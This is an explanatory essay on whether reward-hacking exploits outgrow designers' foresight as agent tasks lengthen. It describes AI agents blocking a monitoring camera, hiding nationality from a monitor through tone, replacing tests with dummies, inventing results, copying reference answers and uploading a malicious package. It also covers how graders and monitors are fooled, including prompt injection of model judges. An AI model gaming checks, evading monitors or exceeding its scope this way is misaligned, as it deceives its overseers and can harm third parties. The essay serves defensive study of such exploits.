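# Do ways of exploiting a reward multiply faster than designers can anticipate as AI agents' tasks get longer?

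## Reward hacking, task length and how designers look for exploits

Reward hacking means getting a high reward or score through behaviour that a system's designers would reject if they understood it. It arises in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI in which an agent attempts a task, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers now train language models this way on software repair, office work and other jobs that take many actions. As those jobs get longer, an agent has more ways to do them and presumably more ways to cheat. Researchers disagree about how much harder this makes it for designers to prevent cheating.

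### Reward as a stand-in for what designers want

Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They describe an environment as the actions an agent can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as files, programs or a simulated website. A task adds a prompt that sets an objective and a grader that scores the result. The grader may be a set of tests that run the agent's code or a second model that marks the work against a rubric. "Verifier" is the general term for whatever decides the reward.

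A verifier usually only approximates what the designers want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r* for the value that designers place on an output and r̃ for the reward that training uses instead. The reward is misspecified whenever r̃ fails to preserve r*'s ranking of outputs. Hacking follows when training pushes the agent toward outputs that raise r̃ while r* falls. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to compression. Designers care about many things, but the reward is a single number (often just pass or fail), so very different pieces of work can get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may both get full marks, and training will then favour whichever is easier to produce.

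An exploit is a particular way of getting reward without doing the intended task, and it doesn't require a bug in the verifier. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model from the company Xiaomi, describes an agent whose task was to repair an old version of a software-testing tool. The agent installed a newer release and read the repair there. Code copied this way can pass every test because it works. But the designers wanted a repair derived from the bug report, and passing the tests no longer shows that they got one.

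An agent's policy is the rule that picks its next action from what it has seen so far. In a language model, the trained weights encode this rule. An action sequence is the ordered list of actions the agent takes in one attempt at a task, and the return is the total reward for that attempt. The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent acts and training adds up its reward.

Steps are hard to count. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to. A step might therefore be a turn of dialogue or a single web request, and two researchers could assign quite different horizons to the same job. Studies tend to use proxies instead, such as hours of work, the length of a chain of subtasks or the size of a code base. By any of these measures, horizons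 are already long. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine agents on attempts that lasted more than five hours, and Barber and Denain found growing interest in longer tasks among their interviewees.

### Single-step and multi-step hacks

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish between single-step and multi-step reward hacking. In a single-step hack, the policy receives a high reward for one undesired action. For example, a chatbot might tell users what they already believe because users rate agreement highly. In a multi-step hack, the policy follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are jointly necessary for the return but individually insufficient.

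Their gridworld, adapted from a toy model that Stuart Armstrong published in 2015, is a simple example of a multi-step hack. An agent moves around a grid, four cells by four in most of the experiments, with two boxes on it and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row points along the row toward the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole and stop, but the agent earns 1 for every box that goes in and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. The episode ends when the camera detects a box dropping into the hole, or after 50 steps. The agent can therefore earn more by pushing in both boxes, but only if the camera doesn't detect the first one.

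A well-behaved policy pushes in one box and earns a little under 1. The hacking policy first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, which lowers its reward by a few hundredths of a point. It then pushes the other box into the hole for a reward of 1. The blocked camera doesn't detect this, so the episode continues and the agent pushes in the blocking box for another 1.

The hack needs both parts of the plan. An agent that blocks the camera but then scores nothing only loses points, and one that scores with the camera unblocked ends the episode after one box, as the designers intended. Doing both returns nearly 2, and even a clumsy version that used all 50 steps would return 1.5. Farquhar and colleagues also kept an ideal score, hidden from the agent, that gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second. On that score, the hack earns zero, minus the points lost for each step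 taken.

Horizon matters here because the agent is rewarded for blocking the camera only several moves later. An agent whose training credits each move only with its immediate reward has no incentive to learn the trick, and Farquhar and colleagues base a training method on this.

The same paper has an example closer to ordinary work. An agent writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code, and its own tests grade the code. The agent can cheat in a single step by copying the expected answers into the code. Another hack needs both steps, because the agent first writes tests weak enough for wrong code to pass and then writes the wrong code.

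The definition of "multi-step" is looser than these examples suggest. If every command counts as a step, the agent that looked up the repair in a newer release also committed a multi-step hack, because installing the release earned nothing by itself but the agent had to do it before it could find and copy the repair. Yet it is easy to foresee that an agent might look up the answer. Since "multi-step" covers both elaborate plans and two-command shortcuts, designers can learn little from the label alone about how hard a hack is to anticipate. A long task also doesn't imply a long exploit, since an agent may work for ten hours and cheat only in the last minute.

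### How designers look for exploits

Designers inspect environments before use, have people or AI agents try to exploit them, monitor the training runs, and fix the problems they find. The Xiaomi team did all of this for one model, so *MiMo-V2.6* is a convenient example.

Environment review is the inspection of a task, its surroundings and its verifier before training or release. Part of this work is removing access to existing answers. The Xiaomi team deleted build logs, leftover patches and compiled files that could give away a solution, removed every later change from each project's version history, and cut off network access to published fixes. This depends on foresight, since reviewers clear a cache only if someone has already realised that it can hold an answer.

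The other part of review is checking the verifier, which requires knowing what a correct solution looks like. A coding agent attempted each of Xiaomi's tasks four times. An auditing agent then wrote down what the task required, judged the four solutions independently and compared its verdicts with the rewards. A solution that passed the tests but failed the audit suggested that the tests had a gap. This method can expose an exploit that nobody had thought of, but only if one of the four attempts happens to use it.

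Designers use red-teaming to search deliberately for exploits. The Xiaomi team gave a "hack agent" examples of earlier hacks and told it to try known exploits and look for new ones in the cleaned environments. The agent found many that the team had not seen in training and that the cleaning had missed. The team fixed the environments and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses, and repeated this until the agent could not find a working exploit in any environment.

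The same repetition appears outside Xiaomi. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three leading models tried to hack 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks without seeing the verifiers' source code. They succeeded on 409, or 22%, and often found several different exploits in the same task, so closing one could leave others open. Red-teamers don't need to know an exploit beforehand, but they do need a way to recognise that a reward was unearned. They also need attackers about as resourceful as the agent that will later train in the environment, because weaker attackers may miss exploits that the agent would find.

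Once training starts, designers can monitor the runs. Zarov and colleagues, who trained their model in 147 environments, reviewed the records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. Some of their checks looked for signs of hacks they already had in mind, such as an agent reading the grader's files. Others could reveal hacks they had not anticipated. For example, when a large group of sessions ended with exactly the same score, it was usually because a constant answer earned easy points. The team also reconstructed the work submitted in the three best sessions in each environment and checked what it did. They first found many classes of problem through these records rather than by reading the environments' code.

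Monitoring lets designers catch hacks they did not predict, but only if they can recognise them. The Xiaomi team set the reward to zero whenever its grading model confirmed that an agent had relied on a leaked or outside answer, and the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training. That figure excludes any hacks the grader could not recognise.

Patching comes last. Designers notice a hack and change the reward, the verifier or the environment so that the hack no longer earns reward. Hardening is a broader term that also covers changes made before any agent has found the weakness. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a routine for benchmarks in which designers detect a pass that the agent did not earn, find and fix the weakness that allowed it, then rerun the task and judge the new results in the same way. Another developer's report,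 *IQuest-Q1* (2026), describes rules that block agents from fetching existing solutions, which the team based on hacks it had already observed.

If the agent has already learned the hack, fixing the environment may not be enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the environments before resuming training.

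Farquhar and colleagues list the assumptions behind patching reward hacks. Someone must be able to tell that the behaviour was bad. The designers must be able to devise a fix that does not break the agent, and to switch the agent off and replace it. All of this must happen before the hack does serious damage. The researchers consider these assumptions reasonable for current systems but expect them to fail for much more capable ones. The first assumption matters most to this dispute because monitoring also depends on it.

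### The question in dispute

The question is whether, as tasks get longer, the work of finding and blocking exploits grows faster than designers' capacity to do it. The amount of work depends on whether designers must find every sequence of actions that cheats or only the single weakness that many such sequences share. Designers' capacity can also change, because AI agents now do much of the searching and auditing.

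Reviewers can also fall behind when a developer produces too many tasks too quickly, even if the tasks are short. By spring 2026 Anthropic was building training environments faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration. Anthropic attributes the problem to the pace of production, not to the length of the tasks.

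Whether an exploit exists is a separate question from whether an agent will use it. In a later assessment of security exercises in which its models had attacked real systems, Anthropic describes a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Its model Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. All three models had the same opening but differed in how readily they took it. Fortune (2026) reports that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after its agents breached the AI company Hugging Face, described the agents' behaviour as score-seeking rather than part of a longer-term scheme. That helps explain why agents use exploits, but not how many exploits exist.

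The number of exploits in an environment doesn't show how much harm they can do. The gridworld hack hurts nobody, but in one of the real incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. One environment may contain hundreds of exploits that only spoil a training run, while another may contain a single exploit that reaches strangers' computers.

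There are three main positions on whether exploits multiply faster than designers can anticipate. The first is that every added step multiplies the action sequences open to an agent, including exploits, so fast that red-teaming and environment review must fall behind. The second is that the exploits agents actually use come from a few recurring causes, such as answers left where the agent can read them, and that designers can list and block those causes however many sequences lead to them. The third is that designers should limit what an agent learns in training, or what it can reach while it works, so that safety does not depend on a complete list.

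## The case that exploits outgrow what designers can foresee

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that an agent with more strategies available is more likely to have one that cheats its reward, just as a more complex program is more likely to contain bugs. It adds that the problem may become more severe for agents that act over longer timescales, but it doesn't estimate how fast the problem should grow. Writers who make similar claims seldom set out every step of their argument.

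### The argument step by step

Reconstructed in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent that chooses among |A| actions at each of H steps can follow |A|^H different action sequences.
2. Some of these sequences earn reward without doing the intended task, and their share of the total shrinks more slowly than the total grows.
3. The number of sequences that designers can examine or foresee grows far more slowly than |A|^H.
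4. Training favours whatever earns reward, so agents will find some of the exploits that designers missed.
5. Therefore, as the horizon grows, red-teaming and environment review fall further and further behind.

An agent that can choose from ten actions at each step has 1,000 possible sequences of three steps and 10 billion of ten steps. An agent that types its own commands has far more than ten actions to choose from. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on long chains of reasoning, uses the same formula as step 1, with the average number of options at each step in place of |A|.

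*SAGE* also points out that the share of sequences that solve a problem shrinks toward zero as the horizon grows. The same may be true of exploits, but their number can still grow while their share shrinks. If the total number of sequences grows tenfold with each added step and the share that cheat halves, the number that cheat still grows fivefold. It falls only if the share drops by more than a factor of ten per step.

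A team that could review 1,000 sequences a day would get through every three-step sequence in one day, but the ten-step sequences would take about 27,000 years. AI reviewers that worked a thousand times faster would cut this to 27 years, and adding three more steps to the task would cancel the gain. Faster review would therefore not help for long if designers had to consider sequences one at a time. No real team works this way, and the main objection to the counting is that designers don't need to.

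### Combinations of components

A more modest version of the argument is based on the number of combinations of components, such as tools, file stores or parts of the verifier, instead of the number of sequences. A team can check every component separately and still miss an exploit that needs two of them. When the agent in Xiaomi's training copied a repair from a newer release, it needed both a way to install packages and a way to read what it had installed, neither of which is a problem alone.

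A set of n components contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. Going from 10 components to 50, a fivefold increase, raises the number of pairs from 45 to 1,225 (about 27 times as many) and the number of triples from 120 to 19,600 (about 163 times as many). Both counts grow much more slowly than the number of sequences, but still faster than a review team that grows in proportion to the number of components.

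*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) comes close to formally proving this version. It borrows an economic model in which workers shift their effort toward whatever their employer can measure. In the paper, an agent divides limited effort among many aspects of quality and puts too little into those that the designers' evaluation doesn't cover.

The number of aspects depends on how many tools the agent has. Wang and Huang assume that T tools produce at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 aspects, where the constant α is the fraction of tool pairs that interact. Each tool adds one aspect, which is whether the agent used it correctly. Each interacting pair adds another, which is whether the agent passed the output of one tool properly to the other. Evaluating each aspect uses at least some fixed amount of the evaluation budget. If the budget grows more slowly than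 T², the share of aspects it covers must fall toward zero as tools are added.

For example, if a tenth of all pairs of tools interact and the designers can evaluate only as many aspects as there are tools, they cover at most 69% of the aspects with 10 tools, 29% with 50 and 9% with 200.

Wang and Huang argue that budgets normally do grow this slowly, because connecting one more tool costs about the same each time, while testing it against every existing tool costs more each time. This is a plausible account of the incentives, but they give no spending figures to support it. Their formula also depends on the number of tools rather than steps, so the result bears on task length only to the extent that longer tasks use more tools.

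One objection is that a single model could judge an agent's whole attempt without listing every aspect. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. This reply is weak because one score can depend on many aspects, as when a task passes only if all fifty of its tests pass. In Wang and Huang's own model, the agent maximises a single weighted total. Their argument holds only if the judge overlooks some aspects, which depends on how good the judge is, not on how many scores it gives.

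They also concede that aspects may overlap, so that effort on an aspect the designers evaluate also improves one they don't. This would weaken the effect without removing it. Their theory predicts that the same model, given more tools, should do worse on the aspects nobody evaluates. They propose an experiment to test this but do not report running it.

### Reasons that do not depend on counting

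Longer tasks might be harder to police for reasons besides the number of possible action sequences. Farquhar and colleagues give three reasons why longer horizons make oversight harder. One is that the space of decisions is larger. Another is that agents get the chance to tamper with the tools of oversight, as the gridworld agent did when it blocked the camera. The third, which they consider the most important, is that agents can reach situations unfamiliar to people, through strategies that no person understands.

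Their example is a Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised it as brilliant only after the game. No human overseer could have predicted how much the move would help.

Move 37 turned out well because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Few jobs have such a precise reward. When an agent earns a high reward with a strategy that nobody understands, it may have found something good that people had missed, or it may have reached an unusual situation in which the verifier gives the wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that designers can't count on noticing such a case or on working out which of the two it is.

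One of their experiments shows how hard an exploit can be to foresee. A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

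After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It conveyed nationality through tone. When finances were identical, it described a Welsh applicant's position favourably and an English applicant's as a cause for concern. A reviewer who checked the text for forbidden words would have found none. But this task had only two steps, so a hack can be very hard to foresee even when the task is short.

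Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a more practical case in *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of 20 large software projects. Each would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, and agents get between two and ten hours. On short coding tasks, reviewers often deal with reward hacking by patching the obvious shortcuts before release. Desai and colleagues give three reasons why this works less well on very long tasks.

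Agents on long tasks have hours to look through files, visible tests and parts of the verifier for a shortcut. Several of the exploit attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more.

Long tasks also tend to need more elaborate verifiers, which offer more places to attack. Desai and colleagues mention reference answers left in the environment, build tools that the agent can overwrite and stored model files that nobody checks. In one task, agents had to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many servers, in another programming language. After about 25 steps, one agent decided that the job was infeasible and looked for a way around the tests. The verifier restored the original test files before it built and tested the project, so the agent altered the build to replace the tests with about 3,000 dummies. The benchmark's defences caught this and every other bypass that the team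 identified. Both restoring files and building a project are ordinary steps for a verifier, but doing them in that order created the opening.

Finally, cheating often takes less effort than honest work. Desai and colleagues found that exploit attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as honest attempts at the same task. The gap might well widen as tasks get longer, because honest work increases with the size of a project, whereas disabling its tests may take about the same effort regardless of size. But they don't compare these token counts with those on short tasks, so we can't tell from their figures whether this happens.

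Agents may also cheat more because honest work is harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzles, each with two ways to cheat: a hidden solution and a bug in the game's logic. For most pairings of model and puzzle, cheating increased as the puzzle got harder. Both kinds of exploit were available at every difficulty level, so cheating can increase even when there are no new exploits to find. Harder tasks can also be shorter. For example, the researchers made the word game Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, which shortens the game.

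Agents can also seek out exploits deliberately. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 forum post, contrasts older systems, which found hacks through random exploration, with recent language models, which often reason about how they will be scored and then cheat on purpose. In a test by the evaluation group METR, for instance, OpenAI's model o3 had to speed up a piece of software. It wrote code that copied the reference solution's output during the test, and labeled this a "cheating route" in a comment.

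An agent that can work out where its score comes from may need to try only a few of the 10 billion sequences. That makes it more plausible that agents will find exploits that designers missed. It also makes the total number of sequences a worse measure of the risk.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

When designers block an exploit, the agent may turn to a similar one, which they would then have to block too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem in a May 2016 talk at Stanford, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the technical explainer site Arbital, describes the problem in more detail.

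Arbital describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for this, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalise the AI whenever it forces drugs on people, and it looks into building a separate machine to do so, then into paying humans to do it.

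Suppose that strategy X best achieves the AI's goal. The designers subtract a penalty P for X, and the AI's behaviour looks acceptable for a while. Then new options open up, and the best remaining strategy is X′, which differs from X just enough to avoid P. X′ resembles X because whatever made X score well is likely to make similar strategies score well too.

Arbital lists three conditions for new exploits to keep replacing blocked ones. The AI must be searching for strategies that meet some criterion, so that blocking one leads it to others. The setting must be too complicated for designers to describe all the relevant strategies similar to a bad one. The designers must also lack an exact definition of what they want.

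Simple games fail at least one of these conditions. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who forbids the centre square can check every other square to confirm that none serves the same purpose. Chess has far too many positions for that, but a program can recognise a win exactly, so designers don't have to keep revising the definition of success. A coding task is a harder case because its tests define exactly what passes, but not what the designers wanted.

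In the same talk, Yudkowsky explains why designers might not foresee even the original bad strategy. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed giving an AI the goal of compressing data about its environment, arguing that science and art both do this. Yudkowsky objected that the AI could score much better by building a device that produces encrypted, random-looking data and then reveals the key, which would make all the data compressible without anyone learning anything. Yudkowsky suggests that people miss such solutions because they discard ideas that seem ridiculous or worthless by their own standards, while the AI searches a larger or different set of options.

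In Yudkowsky's argument, new options appear because the AI gets smarter, not because its task gets longer. To apply the argument to longer tasks, one has to add the assumption that extra steps widen the agent's options in a similar way. That seems reasonable, since an agent with ten hours can carry out plans that an agent with ten minutes can't.

In a comment on the Arbital page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that maximising a goal while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", and for that reason doubted that anyone would build such a system. Current practice is closer to it than Christiano expected. The Xiaomi team, for example, cancelled the reward for any attempt that relied on a leaked answer, which penalised one kind of hack and left the goal otherwise unchanged. But once using a leaked answer earns no reward, an agent may learn to do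 the work rather than look for the nearest alternative hack.

Arbital's companion page *Patch resistance* uses that term for problems that most simple fixes only move elsewhere. It warns against simple fixes but does not claim that the problems have no solution.

### Which steps are arithmetic and which are empirical

The counts of sequences, pairs and triples follow from arithmetic, and so does the claim that exploits multiply if their share of all sequences shrinks slowly enough. Wang and Huang's result is mathematically valid, but how well it describes real agents depends on how many tools interact and how fast evaluation budgets grow, which are empirical questions.

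The other steps are empirical. The formula |A|^H doesn't imply that any sequence cheats, and only measurement can show how the share of cheating sequences changes as tasks get longer. Review capacity depends on money, on how good AI reviewers become and on how many sequences a single fix can block. Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the factual assumption that blocking one exploit usually leaves a similar one that is still rewarded.

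Whether agents find the exploits that designers miss is also an empirical question, and counting the exploits can't answer it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a theoretical paper, suggests that future work should weigh hackability by how likely an agent is to encounter the relevant policies as it optimises its reward. That likelihood could be high even for a rare exploit, because training steers agents toward whatever scores well, but it could also be very low. *SAGE* notes that when reward comes only at the end of a long sequence and few sequences earn it, the agent has little to learn from. An exploit that needs forty exact steps and earns no reward until the last would be hard to learn for the same reason, unless the agent can work it out by reasoning.

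## The case that real exploits fall into a few recurring kinds

The reply to the counting argument is that designers only need to find the causes of exploits, rather than foresee each sequence separately, because one cause can produce an enormous number of sequences.

Suppose an agent chooses among ten actions at each of ten steps, and one of those actions is to open a file that contains the expected answers. About 6.5 billion of the 10 billion possible sequences include that action. A designer who deletes the file stops all the cheating that depends on it without examining any of the sequences. If the task grows to twenty steps, about 88 billion billion sequences include opening the file, and deleting it takes no more work than before.

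This reply succeeds only if the causes are few, designers can recognise them before agents exploit them, and their number grows slowly, if at all, as tasks get longer. There is now fairly good evidence that a few causes explain most known exploits, but much less evidence about how the number of causes changes with task length.

### Eight classes of flaw

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed reported cases of reward hacking on benchmarks and looked for the design flaw that made each one possible. They sorted these flaws into eight classes and checked by hand that the classes covered every reported problem in their review. They later audited ten benchmarks, and the last column of the table shows how many had a major flaw of each class. Four benchmarks are counted under two classes.

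| Class of flaw | What is wrong | Benchmarks (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change things the grader relies on | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution, on disk or online | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs text supplied by the agent as program code | 2 |
| Prompt injection of a model judge | The agent's answer can contain instructions that sway the model marking it | 0 |
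| Weak string matching | The scorer looks for words or numbers that a wrong answer can also contain | 1 |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scorer checks something easier than the task itself | 1 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts a result, such as a test report, that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't need, such as administrator rights | 0 |

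The classes overlap. The researchers' main example of an isolation failure is SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software repairs, but their auditLists its major flaw under trusting untrusted output. Both labels fit because the tests run in the same container the agent worked in, and the grader accepts whatever results the container produces. Another team could reasonably have divided the flaws into six classes or twelve.

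"Evaluation logic gaps" is also broad enough to cover almost any exploit, since a scorer that checks something easier than the task is close to the definition of reward hacking. A list with such a category will look complete whatever agents do. The number of classes, eight, therefore matters less than whether each one identifies something designers can change.

Wang and colleagues turned the classes of exploit into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. The questions cover isolation (six), model judges, scoring and permissions (five each), handling of the agent's input (four), evaluation logic (three) and adversarial testing (two). Designers confirm, for example, that the grading code runs outside the agent's container and that the agent can't read the reference answers. They also run a dummy agent that submits only empty answers, and if a task gives it any points, the scoring logic has a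 gap. Designers can do all of these checks without guessing which actions an agent will take.

For another item, the reviewer goes through every input the scorer reads and considers what would happen if the agent controlled it. If the scorer reads six files, there are six cases to consider, whether the agent works for ten minutes or ten hours. This is the most direct answer to the counting argument, because the amount of review depends on the size of the verifier and not on the number of steps. Task length still matters because, as Desai and colleagues observed, longer tasks tend to need more elaborate verifiers, which have more to review. But a verifier ten times as large has only about ten times as many inputs to check, while a single extra step can multiply the number of action sequences by ten.

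### An audit of ten benchmarks

Going through the checklist by hand takes new work for every benchmark and every revision, so Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to do the audit. The agent works out how a benchmark grades its tasks, scans it for the eight classes of flaw, and writes an exploit meant to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit must run through the benchmark's normal entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation.

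The ten benchmarks contain 8,614 tasks covering software engineering, web browsing, desktop computing and other work. BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. The exploits earned near-perfect scores on all but AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task. There, the exploit succeeded on every task in the database section but scored less than 90% overall.

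Most of the flaws affected either one task or an entire benchmark, and the benchmark-wide flaws accounted for nearly all the tasks that an agent could hack. Isolation failures were fairly uncommon, but a single one could expose every task. Flaws that let the agent run code in the grader, and gaps in the scoring logic, were more common, but the agent usually had to exploit them case by case. A designer could therefore fix dozens of single-task bugs and hardly change the share of tasks that an agent can hack, while moving the grader out of the agent's reach might protect every task.

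In the audit, Desai and colleagues count FrontierSWE as a benchmark of multi-hour tasks and SWE-bench Verified as one of shorter tasks. Both had the same flaw, a grader that relied on output the agent could alter, so in this case the longer tasks did not need a new explanation. Two benchmarks are far too few to establish a trend.

That all 219 flaws fit the eight classes is weaker evidence than it looks, because BenchJack was instructed to work through those classes and assign each finding to one of them. It might have missed a flaw of a ninth kind, or filed it under evaluation logic gaps. The scores are better evidence, because whether an exploit earns the points doesn't depend on how anyone classifies it. They show that familiar flaws are enough to defeat most of these benchmarks, but they don't rule out unfamiliar ones.

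Broad flaws may hide rarer ones. An attacker that can pass every task with one trick has no reason to look for subtler exploits, so the exploits that remain after designers fix the broad flaws could be more varied. BenchJack found ways around many of the team's first patches, mostly on benchmarks with weak isolation.

Flaws can also work in combination. For example, an agent can exploit open internet access only if something useful is online, such as published answers. Under the argument from combinations of components, this is a reason for pessimism. However, eight classes form only 28 pairs and 56 triples, and designers can block an exploit that needs several flaws by removing any one of them.

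Some of the parts an exploit needs are hard to remove because they are not flaws. The agent in Xiaomi's training that copied a repair from a newer release used its ability to install packages, which many honest solutions also need. The checklist recommends limiting internet access to the sites a task requires, but an agent could still copy the repair if the package server is one of those sites. Designers would then have to block particular releases, which requires anticipating this use of the server.

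### How agents cheat on multi-step tasks

BenchJack's exploits came from a system built to attack benchmarks. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, instead recorded how 13 models behaved on multi-step tasks that they could complete either honestly or by a shortcut. Thaman sorts the exploits into six categories:

- **Sequence manipulation:** the agent skips required steps or fakes their results.
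- **Leakage:** it takes answers from material that lies near the task but isn't part of it.
- **Tampering:** it changes the code or settings that measure its work.
- **Proxy gaming:** it satisfies a format check or a stand-in measure without producing the real content.
- **Special-casing:** it tailors its work to the checks it can see.
- **Denial of evaluation:** it tries to stall or crash the grader.

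Sequence manipulation made up 31% of the exploits and leakage 24%, so two of the six categories accounted for over half. A caption in the paper's appendix instead lists tampering second, at 19%. The leakage figure is more likely to be right, because the same caption puts the top two categories at over half, and 31% and 19% add up to only 50%.

The shares also depend on how Thaman ranked the categories. When a run fell into several, Thaman chose the highest-ranked as its primary category, in a fixed order from tampering at the top to special-casing at the bottom. A run in which the agent both read leaked answers and faked a step would count as sequence manipulation rather than leakage. The ranking tends to lower the shares of leakage and the categories below it.

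One of Thaman's examples supports removing the causes of exploits. OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls without a shortcut. It found a folder of precomputed results next to the task and copied the answer in two calls. In a version without that folder, the same agent extracted the records from the log. Its next best option here was the intended task, rather than a similar exploit as the "nearest unblocked strategy" argument would predict.

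Leakage closely matches BenchJack's class for answers shipped with the test. Sequence manipulation, the most common category, has no matching class in BenchJack. In one case, the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a small model and report its accuracy. The submission checker only looked for a model file and numbers in the right format, so the agent invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. Thaman calls this sequence manipulation because the agent skipped the required steps. In BenchJack's terms, it is a gap in the evaluation logic because the checker never tested the small model.

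The two lists differ because Thaman groups exploits by what the agent did, while Wang and colleagues group them by what the designers got wrong. The second approach is more useful to someone fixing the problem. Still, the prominence of skipped steps suggests that longer tasks could add a kind of exploit, since a one-step task has no earlier steps to skip. This kind is added only once, because a task of fifty steps has more places to skip than a task of five, but checking the intermediate work is the remedy for both.

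Thaman's categories have a limitation similar to BenchJack's. Fixed rules classified each run from its log, so an exploit that triggered none of them would not have counted. In a hand check, Thaman agreed with the rules on 47 of 50 flagged runs and found no missed exploits among 50 unflagged ones. Thaman still warns that future models may find new exploits that the current rules miss.

*SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of very long software projects, is a harder test of the claim that exploits fall into a few recurring kinds. Desai and colleagues identified 132 submissions that clearly bypassed the verifier, and they describe seven recurring mechanisms. In three of them, the agent interfered with the tests, the build tool or the program that reports test results. In a fourth, it tried to recover the expected answers from scrambled copies, and in a fifth, it called an existing program that it was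 supposed to rewrite. In the last two, saved results or built-in answers replaced real computation.

Grouped this way, the exploits form a short and familiar list, but the seven specific mechanisms come from six tasks, two from the Kubernetes project and one from each of the others. At this level of detail, the list grows nearly as fast as the number of tasks. The team also chose its defences task by task. One verifier checks that a build tool is unaltered, while another looks for signs that an agent has copied a public clone of the product. Even a general cause, such as access to an existing solution, may take different work to remove from each environment.

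A general defence stopped the most sophisticated bypass in the collection. The agent was extending an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers, and needed a component that rejects invalid programs. About 1,500 steps into the attempt, after a good deal of honest work, it decided to write a component that would recognise the invalid programs in the visible tests and reject only those. This failed because the verifier rebuilt that part of the tests from the official specification before scoring, so the stored answers no longer matched. The designers did not have to predict the agent's steps, because fresh tests would defeat memorised answers however the agent arrived at them. Desai and colleagues concede, though, that an unanticipated type of exploit could still get past their defences.

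### Evidence from software testing

Software testers have long faced a similar growth in possibilities. A device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values has 10²⁰ possible settings, the same as the number of 20-step sequences for an agent with ten actions to choose from at each step. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) investigated how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the number is two.

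Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that a single value triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. Kuhn and colleagues also describe earlier studies with similar results. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, only three involved more than two conditions, and none involved more than four. No failure in either a web browser or a web server needed more than six.

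If exploits are like these failures, designers don't need to try every long combination. They can try every small one, and a single test can include many small combinations at once. A covering array is a set of tests designed to do this. For a chosen number t, it includes every combination of values for every group of t parameters at least once. Three on/off settings have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair:

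| Test | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. If a device fails whenever B is on and C is off, test 4 will reveal it. But if the device fails only when all three settings are on, these tests will miss it, because they cover every pair of values but not every triple.

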